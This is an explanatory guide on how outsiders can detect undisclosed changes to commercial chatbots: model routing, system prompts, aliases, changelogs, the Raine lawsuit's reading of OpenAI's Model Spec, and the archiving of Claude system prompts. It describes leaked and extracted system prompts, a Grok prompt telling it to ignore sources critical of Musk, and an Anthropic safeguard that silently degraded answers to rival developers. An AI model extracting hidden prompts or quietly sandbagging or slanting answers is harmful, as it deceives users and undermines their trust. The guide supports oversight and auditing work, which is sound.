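# Detecting and documenting undisclosed changes to commercial AI models

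## What a provider can change, and what outsiders can see

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Companies called providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run these models on their own machines and sell or give access to them. Most people use a model through an app such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Software developers and most researchers use an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. An endpoint is the address for one named model at one provider. Whether customers use an app or an API, the model stays on the provider's machines, so the provider can change it at any time without the customer installing anything.

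Most changes to a model are routine maintenance. Some affect protective behavior, which is anything a model does to keep users or others from harm, such as giving a crisis line's number, warning about a medicine or refusing a dangerous request. A quiet reversal occurs when a provider removes or weakens such a behavior without announcing it. Journalists, researchers and customers trying to detect one can usually see only the model's input and output text.

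### One message, six layers

Suppose a user types into a chatbot app, "I haven't slept in four days and I don't see the point of carrying on," and the reply nearly always includes a crisis line number. At least six layers affect whether the number appears.

The provider's software first picks a model, a step called routing. One product name can cover several models. In its system card for GPT-5, the document on testing and safeguards that accompanies a release, OpenAI listed fast models and slower "thinking" models. OpenAI (2025) also described a router that sends messages showing acute distress to models meant to calm the conversation and point people to crisis resources. If OpenAI raised the level of distress that triggers this router, fewer such messages would reach those models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that routing works message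 by message and that ChatGPT names the active model on request, so an app user can detect a switch by asking. But nobody outside OpenAI, including API customers, can see the threshold. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, point out that outsiders have no way to test this router by program at scale.

The provider can also change the system prompt, its own instructions to the model, which the software places before the user's words along with descriptions of any tools the model may call, such as web search. Deleting a sentence about crisis lines would weaken protection directly, but adding a seemingly harmless line about style could weaken it too. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its coding assistant, that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality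 reports*, a later evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company withdrew the line. A similar limit in a chat app might lead the model to leave out the crisis number. App users would not see the change unless the provider published the prompt or somebody extracted it. API customers write their own system prompts and mostly avoid the app's, but Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, found that GPT-5 returned the current date through the API even under a custom system prompt, so some provider text was still reaching the model.

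The assembled text then goes to the model, whose behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A provider may train the model further, or store the weights less precisely to save money. Training the model to be less solemn could make it give the crisis number less often. Neither an app user nor an API customer can inspect the weights. The API customer does see a model name, but the provider promises a fixed version only for some names, while others refer to whatever version is current.

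What the model computes is a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random, in proportion. As Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set it out, the probability of token *i* with score *z<sub>i</sub>* is

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

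where *T* is the temperature, a sampling setting. Say that at temperature 0.5 the token leading toward the crisis number has a probability of 90% and its only rival 10%. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, from 9 to 1 down to 3 to 1, and the probability drops to 75% with the weights untouched. The app user cannot see this setting. The API customer can often choose one, which reveals nothing about the app's. How much it matters in practice is unclear. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, varied temperature and a related setting for four models and found no significant change in accuracy. But they used multiple-choice questions that the models answered almost identically every time, which is weak evidence about a sentence in free text.

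Filters check a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes its safety classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect certain requests or harmful outputs. When they detect one, the request moves to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks also cover memory, files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a filter. App users then get a notice and a label naming the model that answered. API customers get a refusal code, usually with a category, and can turn on an automatic retry that names the model that served it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents the format. This is fairly open, but a notice appears only when a filter is triggered. If a provider made its self-harm filter less sensitive, nobody would get a notice about the messages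 it no longer caught.

A provider can also change the harness, the software around the model that sets its defaults, tools, memory and context. A chat harness that trimmed old messages to save computing could drop the line about four sleepless nights before the user's next question reached the model. The app user would notice some forgetfulness at most, and API customers, who build their own harness, would notice nothing. Claude Code had a similar fault. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away, but a bug cleared it on every later turn as well. The API was unaffected. According to Anthropic, the complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, its internal evaluations did not reproduce the problem, and finding the cause of this bug took more than a week. Outsiders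 have far less to work with than Anthropic, which had the source code.

### Why one changed reply proves nothing

Two identical requests can produce quite different replies because software draws each token at random and each token affects the ones after it. Replies can still differ when the temperature is set to zero, which makes the software always choose the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports an experiment in which an open model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

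The same prompt can produce different answers because computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with traffic, affects the order in which the chips add. This causes tiny differences in the tokens' scores, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model chooses. When Thinking Machines rewrote the software to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but commercial customers cannot make that change from outside.

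When a question is repeated, the sources cited in the answers can vary more than the content. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, asked ChatGPT and the matching API 50 health questions, three times each. With web search on, two answers to the same question through the same route shared only about 17 or 18% of their cited pages. The clinical concepts that the answers added overlapped more, at roughly 60 to 65%.

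Because a model's replies to the same prompt vary, comparing one earlier reply with one later reply can't establish that the model changed. If a crisis number appears in 90% of replies and 1,000 people each ask once in March and once in June, about 90 of them will get the number in March but not in June (0.9 × 0.1 × 1,000), even if the provider changes nothing. Each will have a pair of screenshots that looks like a withdrawal. A single reply can also miss a real change. If the rate fell to 60%, a June reply would still contain the number more often than not. Evidence of a change has to come from rates measured over many repeated requests and compared with a two-sample test, a statistical check on whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution.

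### The app and the API are different systems

Most researchers test AI models through the API, because programs can query it thousands of times a day, and then describe their results as applying to "the model". Wang and colleagues tested whether API results also hold for the chatbot apps. They sent identical questions to seven chatbot systems and their closest API equivalents, within seconds of each other, with memory off and web search disabled or discouraged. The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. It was also more consistent, with two runs on the same question agreeing 96.9% of the time, against 94.8% in the apps. Adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts to the API requests only reduced the average absolute gap in scores from 6.5 points to 6.4, though those copies may have been incomplete or out of date. The researchers divided the path from question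 to answer into nine layers and could not observe two of them at all, the serving machinery and the exact weights.

The gap between the app and the API can be much wider for protective behavior. Kirgis and colleagues simulated conversations with users who were developing delusions or conspiracy beliefs, and found that ChatGPT-4o referred people to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. They used only 14 scenarios, so the exact multiple deserves little weight, but anyone who tested only the API would have concluded that the model hardly ever made such referrals.

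The gap between the app and the API can change from one model version to the next, so measuring it once and correcting for it may not work. *Challenges of Auditing* found that with GPT-5.3, the app's replies invited the user to continue in 98% of runs and the API's in 71%; with GPT-5.4 the order reversed, to 67% and 99%. A gap can also open when only one side changes. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025 a version of xAI's Grok scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. In a later round the API still scored 75, but the web replies had fallen to zeros and partial credit. The web version had become less credulous, but a monitor that tested only the API would have missed the change, and would also have missed a loss of protection. Claims about what users experience therefore need tests in the app, even if those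 are slow, because API results support only claims about the API.

### Announced, published, undisclosed

A provider-side change is any change the provider makes, at any layer of the served system, that alters the system's outputs. It is announced if the provider tells users about it, published if it appears in a public document but users aren't notified, and undisclosed if it is neither.

Anthropic supplies real examples of the first two. It announced one change after a report that users could get around the safeguards on its model Fable 5. The company trained a new classifier, described it in *Redeploying Fable 5*, and promised to notify users whenever it blocked a request. Fable 5 had also launched in June 2026 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened some answers to people developing rival AI models, without telling them. Anthropic published this in the system card and expected it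 to affect about 0.03% of traffic, as Fortune (2026) reported, but users who received a weakened answer had no sign of it. The company argued that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them, so they must be sturdier. After an outcry, it apologized and made the safeguard visible, as Willison (2026) recorded in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

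Three invented cases test the definitions harder.

Suppose a provider removes the crisis number from its chatbot's replies and, the same day, edits the matching line in its public behavior guidelines without sending a notice. This is a quiet reversal because the provider did not announce it, even though the revised guidelines are public. A user in distress would not find the change, though someone who compared the old and new guidelines could.

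A second provider emails its customers that replies are now "more natural and concise". The update also halves the rate of medical warnings. The provider has announced the change in style, but nobody reading the email would expect fewer warnings, so the drop in warnings is undisclosed. Each change in behavior gets its own grade, so a single release can have several different grades.

The third provider starts sending messages about extreme dieting from users who appear to be teenagers to a stricter model. This change is also undisclosed, but it adds protection, so it is not a reversal. Such cases should still be included, because if the provider silently removes the rule three months later, it will have quietly reversed a behavior that no document ever mentioned. An investigator who tested only before the rule was added and after it was removed would find no difference. Only tests from the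 months in between would show what users had lost.

### Four questions

An investigator has to treat four questions separately, because answering one rarely answers another: whether the outputs changed, which layer changed, whether the provider disclosed the change, and whether protection decreased.

Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Their method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. When they contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Outsiders often cannot tell what caused a change. A user who no longer gets the crisis number is equally badly off whether a router or a system prompt is to blame, but not knowing the cause limits what an investigator can fairly write. The investigator may be able to prove that the app stopped giving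 the number, but not that the company retrained its model.

Establishing whether a provider disclosed a change requires checking documents and their dates, because test results can't show it. The fourth question requires judgment about what the behavior was for. For example, Anthropic says it keeps adjusting its classifiers to block fewer legitimate requests. Refusal counts would drop after such an adjustment, but whether protection also fell depends on which requests now get through.

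## Tracking version identifiers, changelogs and behavior documents

To show that a provider changed something without telling anyone, an investigator has to know what the provider was telling people at the time. Providers rewrite help pages and retire model names, so the investigator must collect this evidence before having any particular reason to want it. The routine has four steps:

1. With every saved output, record the model name in the request, the model name in the response, the time, the settings, the subscription plan, and whether the output came from the app or the API.
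2. Save the provider's release notes, deprecation notices, usage policies and behavior guidelines on a schedule, perhaps daily for release notes and weekly for the rest. Published system prompts can go in the same archive. Keep each page as displayed as well as its text, because extracted text can lose the symbols that mark a sample reply as good or bad. Put a copy in a public archive such as the Wayback Machine, so that nobody has to trust the investigator's own dates.
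3. Compare each copy with the previous one, using a diff program, which lists the lines that two files don't share.
4. Grade each difference as stricter, looser or neutral for the protective behavior in question, and write down why.

A script can do most of the first three steps. The grading takes judgment, and a mistake there can sink the whole finding.

### What a model name promises

A snapshot is a dated model version that the provider promises to keep fixed. An alias is a name that the provider may point at a newer version. In OpenAI's API, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is a snapshot and "gpt-4o" is an alias. When OpenAI points the alias at a newer snapshot, the replies may change even though the customer's code has not. Responses usually include the name of the model that answered, so a log should record both the name requested and the name returned.

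A model name's appearance is an unreliable guide to whether it always refers to the same model. In March 2025 Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro under a name ending in "03-25", which many customers would have taken for a fixed snapshot. On May 6 it released a newer preview and announced on its developer blog that the March name now pointed to the May model. Customers who had built tests on the March model lost it, and a log of requested names alone would show one unbroken series across two different models. Google had labeled the model a preview, which is a weaker promise than a stable release. Anthropic's "claude-fable-5-2", by contrast, contains no date. Investigators should look up how the provider defines each name and archive that definition.

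A provider can also change a user's saved choice of model. In its release notes for Claude Code, Anthropic (2026) recorded that on November 9 it made Fable 5.2 the default Fable model and switched users who had saved Fable 5.1 to the general name "fable". It switched Pro and Max subscribers at once, but Team and Enterprise customers only when their organization allowed it. Anyone could switch back by typing the older model's full name. Two people who saved the same model in October could have been using different models on November 10, depending on their plan.

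Deprecation notices give the date when a model or feature will be removed. The useful ones also explain what will happen to requests made after that date. Anthropic announced that it would remove fast mode for its model Opus 4.8 on November 30, 2026, and that later fast mode requests would return an error instead of running at standard speed. Google's redirect saved customers work, but it was much easier to miss than an error.

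A provider that keeps its promise not to change a snapshot can still change the filters, hardware or harness. Claude Code has version numbers, but it also fetches feature flags, which the company can switch remotely, so the same version may behave differently on different days. On November 6, Anthropic added a setting that stops the fetching and leaves every flag at its built-in default. Testers who turn it on get a more stable harness, but it differs slightly from the one ordinary users have.

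In November 2023, OpenAI began returning a "system fingerprint" with API replies, a short code for the configuration of the servers behind the model. A customer who sees a new code can tell that something in the configuration changed, but not what. An unchanged code does not prove that nothing changed, because OpenAI decides what the code covers.

App users have less information, as the GPT-4o case showed. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI said it would soon send conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that other models were answering some of their messages. Users got no notice in the chat when a switch happened, and Nick Turley explained the message-by-message switching only after they complained. The change was meant to add protection, but it made the app's menu an unreliable record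 of which model had replied. A researcher who logged "GPT-4o" from the menu would have recorded the wrong model for some of the most sensitive replies, which matter most in a study of crisis referrals.

### Grading release notes

A provider's release notes can prove that it disclosed a particular change, but not that it disclosed every change. They also mix changes to safeguards with trivial ones. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic added a check to Claude Code that asked users before a web or command-line action sent their account email address over the network. Six days later, it narrowed the check so that Claude Code would refuse, without asking, only commands that contained the address and named a User-Agent, the label a program uses to identify itself to a website. Other commands would no longer trigger a prompt. Anthropic listed this second change among more than two dozen in its release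 notes, including one about typefaces.

The entry should grade Claude Code as looser on the commands it no longer asks about and stricter on the narrow group it now refuses outright. Anthropic said it wanted to keep scheduled runs from stalling, which is reasonable. Tests in October and December would miss the broader check, which existed for only six days.

OpenAI's main behavior document is the Model Spec, a long public description of how it wants its models to act. OpenAI (2025) keeps dated editions at separate addresses, which makes successive versions easy to compare. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, OpenAI said it would stop writing a blog post for every update and pointed readers to the Spec's website instead. Some revisions still get a post, such as *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, which announced new principles for users under 18. Under this policy,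 OpenAI could announce the protections it adds but publish removals without announcing them, and only people who compared editions would notice the removals.

### The Raine family's three documents

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August and amended their complaint on October 22 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says*, 2025). Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* compares three OpenAI documents to argue that the company twice removed protections on purpose. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, reported that this changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

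The earliest document, a set of OpenAI guidelines from July 2022, called for "a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'" in response to requests for "inappropriate content". This included content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The lawyers conclude that ChatGPT had to refuse "any discussion of suicide or self-harm", and that the rule lasted until May 2024.

That reading goes further than the passage, which covers people who request certain content. Someone who confides a suicidal thought has not obviously requested any. OpenAI also said in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) that it was sharing only the portion of its guidelines on political and controversial topics, so it may have had separate guidance on users in distress. And a document dated July 2022 can't show by itself which rules applied in April 2024.

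The second document is the first draft of the Model Spec, dated May 8, 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o. An archived copy is available as OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024). On mental health, OpenAI wrote that the assistant should make users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources when applicable, and that it "should not change or quit the conversation". The lawyers are right that this last instruction does not appear in the 2022 passage. But in the same draft OpenAI also wrote that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and gave an example in which the assistant refuses to describe suicide methods.

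The family's press summary, *OpenAI Deliberately Removed Suicide Prevention Safeguards Twice Before Teen's Death* (2025), calls staying engaged the "primary directive" and the ban on encouragement secondary. OpenAI's draft ranked them the other way around. It made the ban a rule, which developers and users could not override, and staying in the conversation a default, which they could.

The lawyers' reading of the third document, which OpenAI (2025) published on February 12, 2025, is the weakest. They argue that OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of "disallowed content" and moved it to a section that merely urged care. As Ostrovsky noted, the list was new in that edition, so self-harm can't have been on it before. The self-harm ban had been in a rule about information hazards. The new edition gave it its own section, "Do not encourage self-harm", and placed it at platform level, the highest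 level, which developers and users cannot override. The lawyers concede that the ban remained but argue that OpenAI knew it was ineffective. They also quote OpenAI's aim of maximizing users' autonomy but omit the sentence's opening words, "To the extent it is safe and feasible".

The February edition did loosen one instruction, though the lawyers put little weight on it. In May 2024 OpenAI wanted the assistant to encourage distressed users to seek support and, when applicable, to provide crisis resources. Under the February wording, the assistant should, "when appropriate", gently encourage them to consider support, reinforce their positive behavior, "and/or" provide those resources. A reply that praised the user's courage and gave no phone number could comply with the literal wording. The new self-harm section partly offsets this by requiring the assistant to convey that help exists, and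 to advise seeking it immediately if the user is in imminent danger. The instruction is still weaker for distressed users who do not seem to be in imminent danger.

| Editions | Change in the text | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | Refusing content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm becomes a ban on encouraging or enabling it | Mixed: "depicts" is gone, "enable" is new |
| 2022 to 2024 | New guidance to stay in the conversation and offer crisis resources | Looser if the 2022 refusal rule covered people in distress, stricter if it did not |
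| 2024 to 2025 | The self-harm ban gets its own section, with advice to seek immediate help in imminent danger | Stricter |
| 2024 to 2025 | A new "disallowed content" list omits self-harm | Neutral, because the ban remains elsewhere |
| 2024 to 2025 | "Should not" quit the conversation becomes "should never" | Looser if ending the conversation would protect the user |
| 2024 to 2025 | Encouraging support and giving crisis resources become options joined by "and/or" | Looser |

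Two of the grades depend on whether a flat refusal protects a suicidal person, which comparing documents can't settle. The lawyers think it does, and cite a letter in which clinicians urged that ChatGPT say it is not human and send suicidal users to people who can help. Under OpenAI's February edition, changing the subject is a violation. A refusal with a crisis number might satisfy both sides, but "I can't answer that" on its own could leave someone with nobody to talk to.

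OpenAI did not respond to Ostrovsky's request for comment. In its answer to the court in November 2025, it denied responsibility, attributed the death to misuse of ChatGPT, and said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The family has asked for a jury trial. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) described further suits against OpenAI that eight state attorneys general filed in October 2026.

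### Why the text and the behavior can part ways

OpenAI explained in 2023 that human reviewers follow its guidelines when they rate sample outputs, and that the model then generalizes from the ratings. A new sentence in the guidelines can therefore affect replies only after reviewers apply it and the model is trained on their ratings, and either step may distort it. Edelson PC writes that the Spec "reprogrammed" ChatGPT, which suggests a more direct effect than OpenAI described.

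In the May 2024 draft of the Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", though parts drew on guidance already in use for training. This complicates the family's case, because a text that OpenAI had not yet used is unlikely to have changed a model it released five days later. It doesn't clear OpenAI either, because the instruction to stay in the conversation may have come from the older internal guidance. In that case, the change happened earlier, on a date that the public documents do not give. In February 2025, OpenAI again cautioned that its production models did "not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

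The family also points to Adam's messages. According to their summary, he had a few dozen chats a day in January 2025, of which 1.6% contained self-harm language. By April he had 300 a day, and the share was 17%. They attribute the rise to the February revision, but they also say in their complaint that ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with him in January. The figures also come from one boy in deepening distress, and could have looked much the same if OpenAI had not changed the Spec.

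Behavior can also vary while the text stays the same. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the family sued, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The complaint cites OpenAI's own test results for GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions: 100% success with single questions and 73.5% with multi-turn conversations. The two tests may differ in other ways, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. Still, the written ban was a poor description of how GPT-4o behaved.

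A provider can also improve a model's behavior without a new principle. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes a model update that targeted replies about psychosis, self-harm and emotional reliance on AI, and presents it as building on principles already in the Spec. An outsider could not have learned from those existing principles when ChatGPT began to follow them more closely.

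Comparing documents still helps an investigator decide what to test. The "and/or" in the February 2025 edition suggests measuring, before and after each new model, how often ChatGPT gives a crisis number to users who are distressed but not in immediate danger.

### When the provider rewrites everything

Comparing versions line by line works when a provider edits a few sentences, but it fails after a reorganization like the one in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026. OpenAI rearranged the Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's own agency, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also added sections, retired much of its style guidance and adjusted some behavioral defaults.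 An investigator most needs to find the adjusted defaults, but they are spread through a document in which nearly everything else has moved.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also now writes "GPT" where it used to write "the assistant". If "The assistant must not encourage self-harm" becomes "GPT must not encourage self-harm", a diff program will show one deleted line and one added line, though the rule is the same. With a rule on almost every line, the diff will be nearly as long as the two editions combined. If OpenAI has also moved the rule to another chapter, its old and new versions may appear many pages apart in the diff.

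An important change can be small compared with the rest of an update. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found that OpenAI had moved or reworded a lot of text piecemeal. He judged the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with its red lines unchanged. But OpenAI had moved a rule about controlling the side effects of the model's actions from root level, the highest, to user level, where users can override it. Such a move can weaken a rule without changing its wording. OpenAI listed this one in its changelog, and Mowshowitz relayed an AI model's view that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

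He also noticed that OpenAI's explanation of the purpose of root-level rules now put less emphasis on preventing physical harm. He objected to OpenAI calling the deletions "style guidance", since they included whole sections on loving humanity and being curious. Investigators should likewise read deleted text before accepting a provider's description of it.

A better method is to compare rules instead of lines. The investigator first replaces "the assistant" with "GPT" in the old copy, which removes most of the false differences. The investigator then lists the old edition's protective rules, noting the situation that triggers each one, the response it requires, its level of authority and its sample replies. A rule counts as missing only if a search of the whole new edition finds no counterpart. Searching the May 2024 draft this way would have shown the Raines' lawyers that it had no "disallowed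 content" list from which OpenAI could remove self-harm. Comparing the entire Spec could take days, but an investigator who studies only crisis referrals might have a dozen rules to trace.

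## Comparing published and leaked system prompts

A system prompt, unlike a behavior document such as the Model Spec, can change a model's replies without retraining, so an edit can take effect the same day. Outsiders get these prompts either from the provider, when it publishes them, or from leaks, in which someone gets the model to output its prompt and posts the result.

System prompts can protect users. Anthropic reported in the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that the models had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the Claude.ai prompt had largely fixed this. Some of the protection in those conversations therefore depended on text that Anthropic could quickly delete and that API customers never had.

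### How Willison's archive works

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, keeps an archive of the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude apps. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) explains how he built it. Once a day, a script collects the prompts from Anthropic's documentation site. The archive stores them in Git, which records a project as a series of dated changes called commits. Each model family, such as Fable or Opus, has a file whose history shows the changes from one release to the next. Each model version also has its own file, which shows edits that Anthropic made without releasing a new model, such as the two made to Opus 4's prompt.

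Anthropic's prompts go back to 2024, but Willison built the first version of the archive in April 2026, so he back-dated the older commits to the dates Anthropic had put on the prompts. This puts the history in order, but the accuracy of the early dates depends on Anthropic. If the company had revised an old entry before Willison first copied it, the archive would not show the revision. Daily collection dates later changes more reliably, but it records when the text appeared on the website, which may not be when the app started using it.

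With the texts in Git, a reader can compare any two versions on GitHub. Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, also points to Git's "blame" command, which shows the date each line was added. Willison used a script to search every prompt at once and found that Fable 5.1's was the first to link to websites outside Anthropic. It links to three, which give safety information about drugs.

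The archive also includes short summaries of the changes. For each one, a script sends GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, a comparison with the added and removed words marked. Marking individual words helps because a paragraph in a prompt is often one long line, and an ordinary diff would show the whole line as changed even if only one word was new. Luna also gets both full prompts, so it can check whether a passage that looks new was already there. Willison did not want Claude to summarize its own instructions, in case they affected how it assessed them.

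Willison asked Luna to list only the most interesting changes. Luna's five-point summary of the changes from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 omits a new rule about self-harm, which someone studying replies to users in crisis would want to see first. The summaries help readers choose which comparison to read, but they don't replace reading it.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 system prompts* (2026) is dated June 9, and its *Claude Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026) is dated September 1. Much of the text added in the later prompt concerns copyright. Claude must refuse to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, and must keep refusing narrower versions of the same request for the rest of the conversation. It also must not draw known characters. Willison doubted the timing was a coincidence, because news had broken days earlier that two music publishers were suing Anthropic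 over lyrics.

Anthropic also deleted a paragraph on dependency that had been in Fable 5's prompt. It said that Claude does not want to foster over-reliance on itself, and told Claude never to thank people merely for reaching out, ask them to keep talking, or express a wish for them to continue. The Fable 5.1 prompt keeps only a narrower rule, that Claude must not ask users to stay once they indicate that they are ready to go. This rule does not cover a user who writes at two in the morning that nobody else understands them, because they have not tried to leave. Claude still has general instructions to look after that user's wellbeing, but no explicit instruction not to invite more conversation.

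| Change in the published prompt | Grade |
|---|---|
| The paragraph against encouraging dependency is gone | Looser, though Claude still may not ask departing users to stay |
| Claude must not tell people that self-harm works or helps, even if they say so themselves | Stricter |
| "Generally decline" specific guidance on illegal drugs becomes a flat refusal of dosing protocols, with links to harm-reduction sites | Mixed: a firmer refusal, but an easier route to outside advice |
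| Disclaimers and caveats should be brief | Looser if Claude shortens or drops a safety warning |
| New rules on lyrics, artworks and characters | Neutral for users' safety |
| The procedure for ending abusive conversations is gone | Neutral, because the tool apparently still works |

Anthropic published the new text without explaining why it had removed the language on dependency. Anyone can read both published versions, but a user of the app would have had no notice of the change. Whether it is a quiet reversal depends on whether Claude's behavior became less protective, which cannot be determined from the two texts.

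### Whether a deleted line means lost protection

Providers often add a line to correct a fault in one model and delete it when the next model doesn't have that fault. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) gives a clear example. Opus 4.6's prompt stated that Donald Trump was the current president because the model would otherwise deny it. Opus 4.7 had more recent knowledge, so Anthropic could drop the line. The same update strengthened protections by expanding the child safety rules and adding a rule against giving precise diet figures to people who show signs of disordered eating.

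The same update removed an instruction in Opus 4.6's prompt to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison presumed that the new model, Opus 4.7, no longer overused them. The instruction was also absent from Fable 5's prompt in June, but it returned in Fable 5.1's, this time with an explanation. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, suspects that the habit was hard to train out of the model, or that somebody reported it too late. Either way, a later model may need an instruction that an earlier one did not. The instruction was missing for four and a half months between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.1, which hardly matters for a verbal tic but would matter for a safety rule.

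Anthropic also has a general reason to shorten prompts. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, staff member Tariq Shihipar said that the Fable 5 generation works better with fewer instructions and examples. This makes any single deletion less suspicious, but it does not explain the deletion of the dependency paragraph very well, because Anthropic was adding several long paragraphs on copyright to the same prompt.

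Breunig suggests the paragraph was deleted because, at best, it had been making Claude end conversations abruptly or, at worst, it had been reducing use of the product. He said he would love to see the data behind the decision. Without that data, neither explanation has much support.

An experiment would help more than further reading. Through the API, an investigator could run both models with and without the deleted paragraph and count the replies that invite the user to keep talking. As a hypothetical example, suppose Fable 5 does this in 20% of replies without the paragraph and 2% with it. If Fable 5.1 does it in only 2% of replies without the paragraph, the newer model does not need it. If Fable 5.1 does it in 20% without the paragraph and 2% with it, Anthropic has deleted an effective instruction. The investigator would still have to check the app, where Claude receives a lot of other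 text.

### What the published text leaves out

Some of that other text concerns end_conversation, a tool that lets Claude end a conversation. Fable 5's prompt allowed Claude to use it on an abusive user after a single warning. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 does not mention the tool, but when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the reply described a procedure in which the model tries several times to redirect the conversation, then warns the user, and only then ends it. According to the reply, these rules came from a separate block of instructions, one of several that the software adds depending on which features are switched on.

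A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Anthropic confirms that its published prompts are incomplete. It explains in *System prompts* that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use unpublished versions. Anthropic has also served this page without that notice, so an archive should keep the notice with the prompts. Anthropic doesn't publish the tool descriptions either, but Willison got Opus 4.7 to list 23 tools, including web search and a recipe display.

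Leaks can fill part of this gap. Breunig worked from a leaked copy of Fable 5.1's prompt that included rules on web search and on what Claude may store about a user. The dependency paragraph is also missing from the wellbeing section of that copy. If the leak is genuine, Anthropic probably removed the paragraph from chats with web search too. In the storage rules, the earlier list of sensitive financial details included income and debts. The new list adds exceptions for rent and loan payments and the name of a person's bank, which Claude may store. Breunig interprets this as a clarification prompted by everyday requests. A privacy researcher might well consider the new rule looser, but would not have found the change in the published prompts.

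A published prompt can also be a template, with blanks that the software fills in for each conversation. Fable 5.1's prompt has one harmless blank, for the current date and time. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, published its prompts in Jinja, a template language that can insert whole passages or include a paragraph only when some condition is true. A template could, for example, include a paragraph about crisis lines only when a hidden variable marks the user as high-risk. If the provider raised the threshold for that mark, the paragraph might disappear from half of those users' prompts, but the archived template would not change.

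Anthropic openly does something similar. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, it names six reminders that it may send to Claude during a conversation, for instance when a classifier detects something, and promises never to send one that reduces Claude's restrictions. An archive would show if Anthropic deleted a reminder's name or withdrew that promise, but not if it edited a reminder's text.

### The Grok incidents of 2025

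xAI began publishing its prompts after two embarrassments. In February 2025, users on X, Elon Musk's social network, asked Grok 3 to name the platform's biggest spreader of disinformation and to show its instructions. In an archived conversation that Euronews (2025) described, Grok called Musk a "notable contender" but revealed an instruction to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction. As Fortune (2025) reported, he blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and said that the company had reversed the change once people pointed it out. Euronews then asked Grok the question again and got "Elon Musk" without qualification. Here the recited text, the company's admission and the change in behavior all agreed, which is about as good as evidence from a leak gets.

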